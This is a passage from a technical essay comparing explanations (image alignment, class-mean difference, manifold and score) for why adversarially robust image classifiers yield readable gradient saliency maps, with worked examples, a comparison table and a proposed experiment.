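| (2.5, 1) | (4, 3) | 5 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The shift also multiplies every implicit density by exp(h). Setting h(x) = log p*(x) − z₁(x) gives the first class whatever density p* we choose, without changing any decision. We therefore cannot infer the density implied by one logit from a network's robustness. The off-surface freedom described earlier is different because using it can shrink the margin, so robust training can remove it.

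This leaves both explanations incomplete for single-logit maps, because the margin does not depend on h, and the score explanation specifies what h should be but not why training would produce it. Srinivas and Fleuret leave this question open but suggest that ordinary training may penalise gradients implicitly.

A penalty on the gradients of all the logits, however, favours a different h. The sum Σ‖∇z_i + ∇h‖² is smallest when the shifted gradients add up to zero. For two classes that are normally distributed around the means μ and −μ, with the same variance v in every direction, the scores are (μ − x)/v and (−μ − x)/v, which add up to −2x/v. The penalty would leave the gradients μ/v and −μ/v and remove the common part −x/v, which is needed to describe the class densities but not to classify x.

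Srinivas and colleagues provide some evidence that the common part becomes more like a score. For their main CIFAR-10 comparison, they summed the gradients of all ten logits and compared the sum with the score of an unconditional diffusion model, which describes images of all classes together. Adding h to each logit changes this sum by 10∇h, so no theory of decision boundaries predicts what the sum should look like. Its similarity to the score nevertheless rose before falling again. The score of the implicit density of all images would be the probability-weighted average Σp_i∇z_i, not the plain sum, but only the score explanation predicts the resemblance. Comparing single-logit gradients with a class-conditional diffusion model gave the same trend.

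### What should the gradient resemble?

The geometric explanations also predict different gradients. Suppose an image is (3, 1, 1), which is also the mean of its class, and the mean of the other class is (3, −1, 0). If the gradient points along the image, it is a multiple of (3, 1, 1). If it points along the difference between the class means, as it does when the boundary is not tilted, it is a multiple of (0, 2, 1). Under ℓ∞ attacks, the best linear classifier puts all its weight on the pixel where the means differ most, so its gradient is a multiple of (0, 1, 0). The cosine between the first two predictions is only 0.40.

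The prediction from class means has much in common with the score explanation. In the example with normally distributed classes, the difference between the two class scores is 2μ/v, which points in the centroid direction. Ganz and colleagues' class-mean target, r_i − x, is proportional to the score of a normal distribution centred on the class mean. The two explanations differ in the term −x/v, which both class scores share. This term appears only in single-logit gradients because it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

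A score points, on average, against the image vector. Integration by parts shows that the average of ⟨x, ∇log p(x)⟩ over the data is −n for any smooth density in n dimensions that falls off quickly enough. In a ReLU network without biases, ⟨x, ∇z_i⟩ equals the logit z_i, so the logit gradient cannot be the score if the predicted logits are mostly positive. The alignment α does not show this disagreement because it uses the absolute value of the inner product. Etmann and colleagues found inner products centred near zero on ImageNet, which favours neither sign.

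The table lists what each explanation predicts, including cases where it makes no prediction.

| Case | Resembles the image | Resembles the class difference | Manifold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero moves to another pixel value | Target changes | No change | No change | No change |
| ℓ∞ attack instead of ℓ2 | Fewer, stronger pixels | Fewer, stronger pixels | No prediction as stated | No prediction |
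| Very strong robust training | Alignment keeps rising | Approaches one fixed picture | Readability falls | No prediction from robustness alone |
| Irrelevant, varying background | Appears | Disappears | Disappears | Appears for one logit, cancels in differences |
| All images have equal length | Parallel to the image | Points towards the other class | Perpendicular to the image | Perpendicular, if the density is uniform on the surface |
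| No continuous data surface | Still applies | Applies if classes have useful means | Does not apply | Needs added noise |
| Following the gradient | No prediction | Adds the class difference | Stays near the surface | Produces class images |

### Images of equal length

The sharpest conflict arises when every image vector has the same length r. Let x(t) be any smooth path through the data. Since ⟨x(t), x(t)⟩ = r² throughout, differentiating gives

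2⟨x(t), x′(t)⟩ = 0

Every direction along the surface is therefore perpendicular to the image, so the manifold explanation predicts a gradient with zero alignment. The image-alignment explanation predicts a gradient parallel to the image.

The two predictions also limit each other when neither holds exactly. The unit vector x/‖x‖ is perpendicular to the surface, so the component of the gradient along it belongs to g_off. By Pythagoras' theorem,

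cos²(g, x) + ‖g_on‖²/‖g‖² ≤ 1

At x = (4, 3) on a circle of radius 5, the gradient (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.96 with the image and a tangent ratio of 0.28. On such data, the squares of these two quantities always add up to 1, so no gradient can have both above 0.71.

In a ReLU network without biases, the linearized margin ρ̃ equals α†, so the cosine between the binarized gradient and the image is ρ̃/‖x‖. At least a fraction (ρ̃/‖x‖)² of the gradient's squared length therefore lies off the surface. Increasing the linearized margin moves the gradient further from the direction that the manifold explanation predicts.

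With biases or other flexible layers, the network has a choice. Compare the logit differences

f(x) = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and q(x) = (3x₁ + 4x₂)/‖x‖

The functions f and q are equal on every image of length 5 and have the same margins, but the gradient of q is always perpendicular to the image. At (4, 3), both functions equal 4.8. An ℓ2 attack of size 1 can lower f to 3.8. An attack of the same size can turn the image vector by at most arcsin(1/5) ≈ 11.5 degrees, which lowers q to 4.42. The worst-case cross-entropy loss is 0.022 for f and 0.012 for q.

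The same comparison holds for other images. If δ is the angle between x and (3, 4), an attack of size ε reduces f to r cos δ − ε and q to r cos(δ + arcsin(ε/r)). The value of q is higher whenever the margin r cos δ exceeds ε, so adversarial training favors q over f on every image whose classification the attack cannot change. A gradient penalty also favors q, because at (4, 3) the gradient of q has length 0.28, while that of f has length 1.

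This seems to contradict Walker and colleagues, who prove that the best gradient is parallel to the image. However, their norm limit also counts the offset of the affine approximation. At (4, 3), f has an offset of zero and q has an offset of 4.8, so q uses far more of their limit. They also treat each image in isolation. When the data cover the circle densely, neighbouring images fix the slope along it, leaving only the radial slope free. If the offset is unrestricted, robust training can then remove the radial slope. This could be why they found less alignment when they added shifted and rotated digits, although the digits did not all have the same length.

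The conflict can disappear if images vary in contrast. Suppose that whenever x is in the data, so is ax for values of a near 1. The derivative of ax with respect to a is x, so the image vector is tangent to the surface, and a gradient parallel to it satisfies both predictions. But the gradient need not be parallel to x. If contrast carries no information about the class, an optimal classifier of clean images has the same output at x and ax, so its gradient is still perpendicular to x.

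Noise or attacks of fixed size change this, because a higher-contrast image is then easier to recognise. Suppose one class consists of the images μ and 2μ and the other of −μ and −2μ, where μ has length 1 and the noise has variance 1 per pixel. The optimal logit difference is 2.4 at μ and 4.9 at 2μ, and its gradient at both points is parallel to the image. Robustness and varying contrast together can therefore produce image alignment without relying on the origin of a linear classifier. No published experiment seems to have compared networks trained on equal-length and varying-contrast versions of the same images.

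### Evidence on the other conflicts

Raw image alignment depends on where the origin is, which counts against it as an explanation of readable saliency maps. In the linear example, moving the origin changed α from 4.8 to zero without changing the map a person sees. Tangent directions, class differences and scores do not change when the origin moves.

The effect of the attack norm counts in favour of the margin explanation. Etmann and colleagues left this effect open, and Lunk and colleagues later found that ℓ∞ training made gradients somewhat sparser while ℓ2 training did not. Neither the manifold nor the score explanation is stated in terms of a norm, but the manifold argument about penalties changes if ℓ2 is replaced with ℓ1, the dual norm for ℓ∞ attacks. Suppose the data lie along (2, 1) and separating the classes requires ⟨w, (2, 1)⟩ = 5. The shortest weights in the ℓ2 norm are (2, 1),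 which lie along the data. In the ℓ1 norm they are (2.5, 0), with 20 per cent of their squared length perpendicular to the data. Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks should therefore have lower tangent ratios than equally robust networks trained against ℓ2 attacks. Bordt and colleagues tested only ℓ2 attacks, so their results cannot settle whether this prediction holds.

Very strong robust training appears to favour the manifold explanation, since Srinivas and colleagues found that similarity to a score declined, while the image-alignment explanation predicts steady growth. But Etmann and colleagues measured a different quantity, alignment with the image. It kept rising on ImageNet, perhaps because no network reached the excessive regime, and levelled off on MNIST. The class-difference explanation also allows for a decline, because a network that becomes almost linear has nearly the same gradient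 for every image. Measuring both quantities on the same networks would show whether the results conflict.

Results on images with irrelevant backgrounds are evidence against image alignment. On BlockMNIST, robust networks' gradients left out the uninformative block. Srinivas and colleagues built a similar dataset with a digit and a fixed letter "A", and added noise to either the digit or the letter. The standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter, and ℓ2 adversarial training made this difference much larger. This supports the manifold explanation, but a classifier that follows the difference between classes would also ignore the letter.

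These datasets are a poor test of the score explanation. A fixed pattern is already at its most probable value, where its score is zero, so it would not appear even in the score of a single class. A background that varied from image to image would generally have a nonzero score, so it would appear in single-logit gradients if they were true scores, but not in logit differences.

When data do not lie on a continuous surface, only the margin explanation applies directly. Walker and colleagues' results on tabular data are consistent with this explanation but do not rule out the others.

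The margin explanation does not predict what happens when drawing with gradients, since a formula for the gradient at x does not determine the gradients at later steps. The score explanation predicts that following the score leads towards images that are more probable for the class. It also predicts where to stop, at least for a normally distributed class, because the score is zero at the mean, whereas the difference between two linear logits has the same gradient everywhere and pushes the image past the class. But staying on the data manifold is not enough to produce a meaningful change. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* points to adversarial examples that lie on the manifold, and replaces ordinary distances with ones based on a robust network's features to avoid them.

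### An experiment to separate the explanations

Bordt and colleagues' generated digits would be a good starting point because their exact tangent space is available. One version of the dataset could give every image vector the same length, and another could randomly scale each image's contrast, for example by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The rescaled surface would have at most 10 dimensions in the first version and 11 in the second, where the image vector is the additional direction. To test the treatment of backgrounds, one could place a varying but uninformative object beside each digit and add the object's variations to the tangent space.

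On each version, one would train networks with biases against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, from very weak ones to ones strong enough to ruin accuracy. Networks without biases would serve as a check, since their alignment has to equal their linearized margin. For each network, the same set of test images should give the margin and the following properties of the binarized gradient:

- its signed cosine with the image;
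- its cosine with the difference between the two class means;
- the share of its squared length in the tangent space;
- its sparsity.

The logit shift cannot affect any of these measurements. A separate test would compare single-logit gradients with a score estimated from the same images.

If image alignment causes readable maps, the cosine between the gradient and the image should rise with robustness even when all images have equal length. If the manifold explanation is right, that cosine should fall towards zero in networks with biases while the tangent share rises, and the uninformative object should fade. A gradient that turned towards the class difference without a comparable rise in the tangent share would favour boundary tilting. Retraining with the origin moved, and measuring the cosine from the new origin, would show whether any image alignment depends on how the pixels are encoded.
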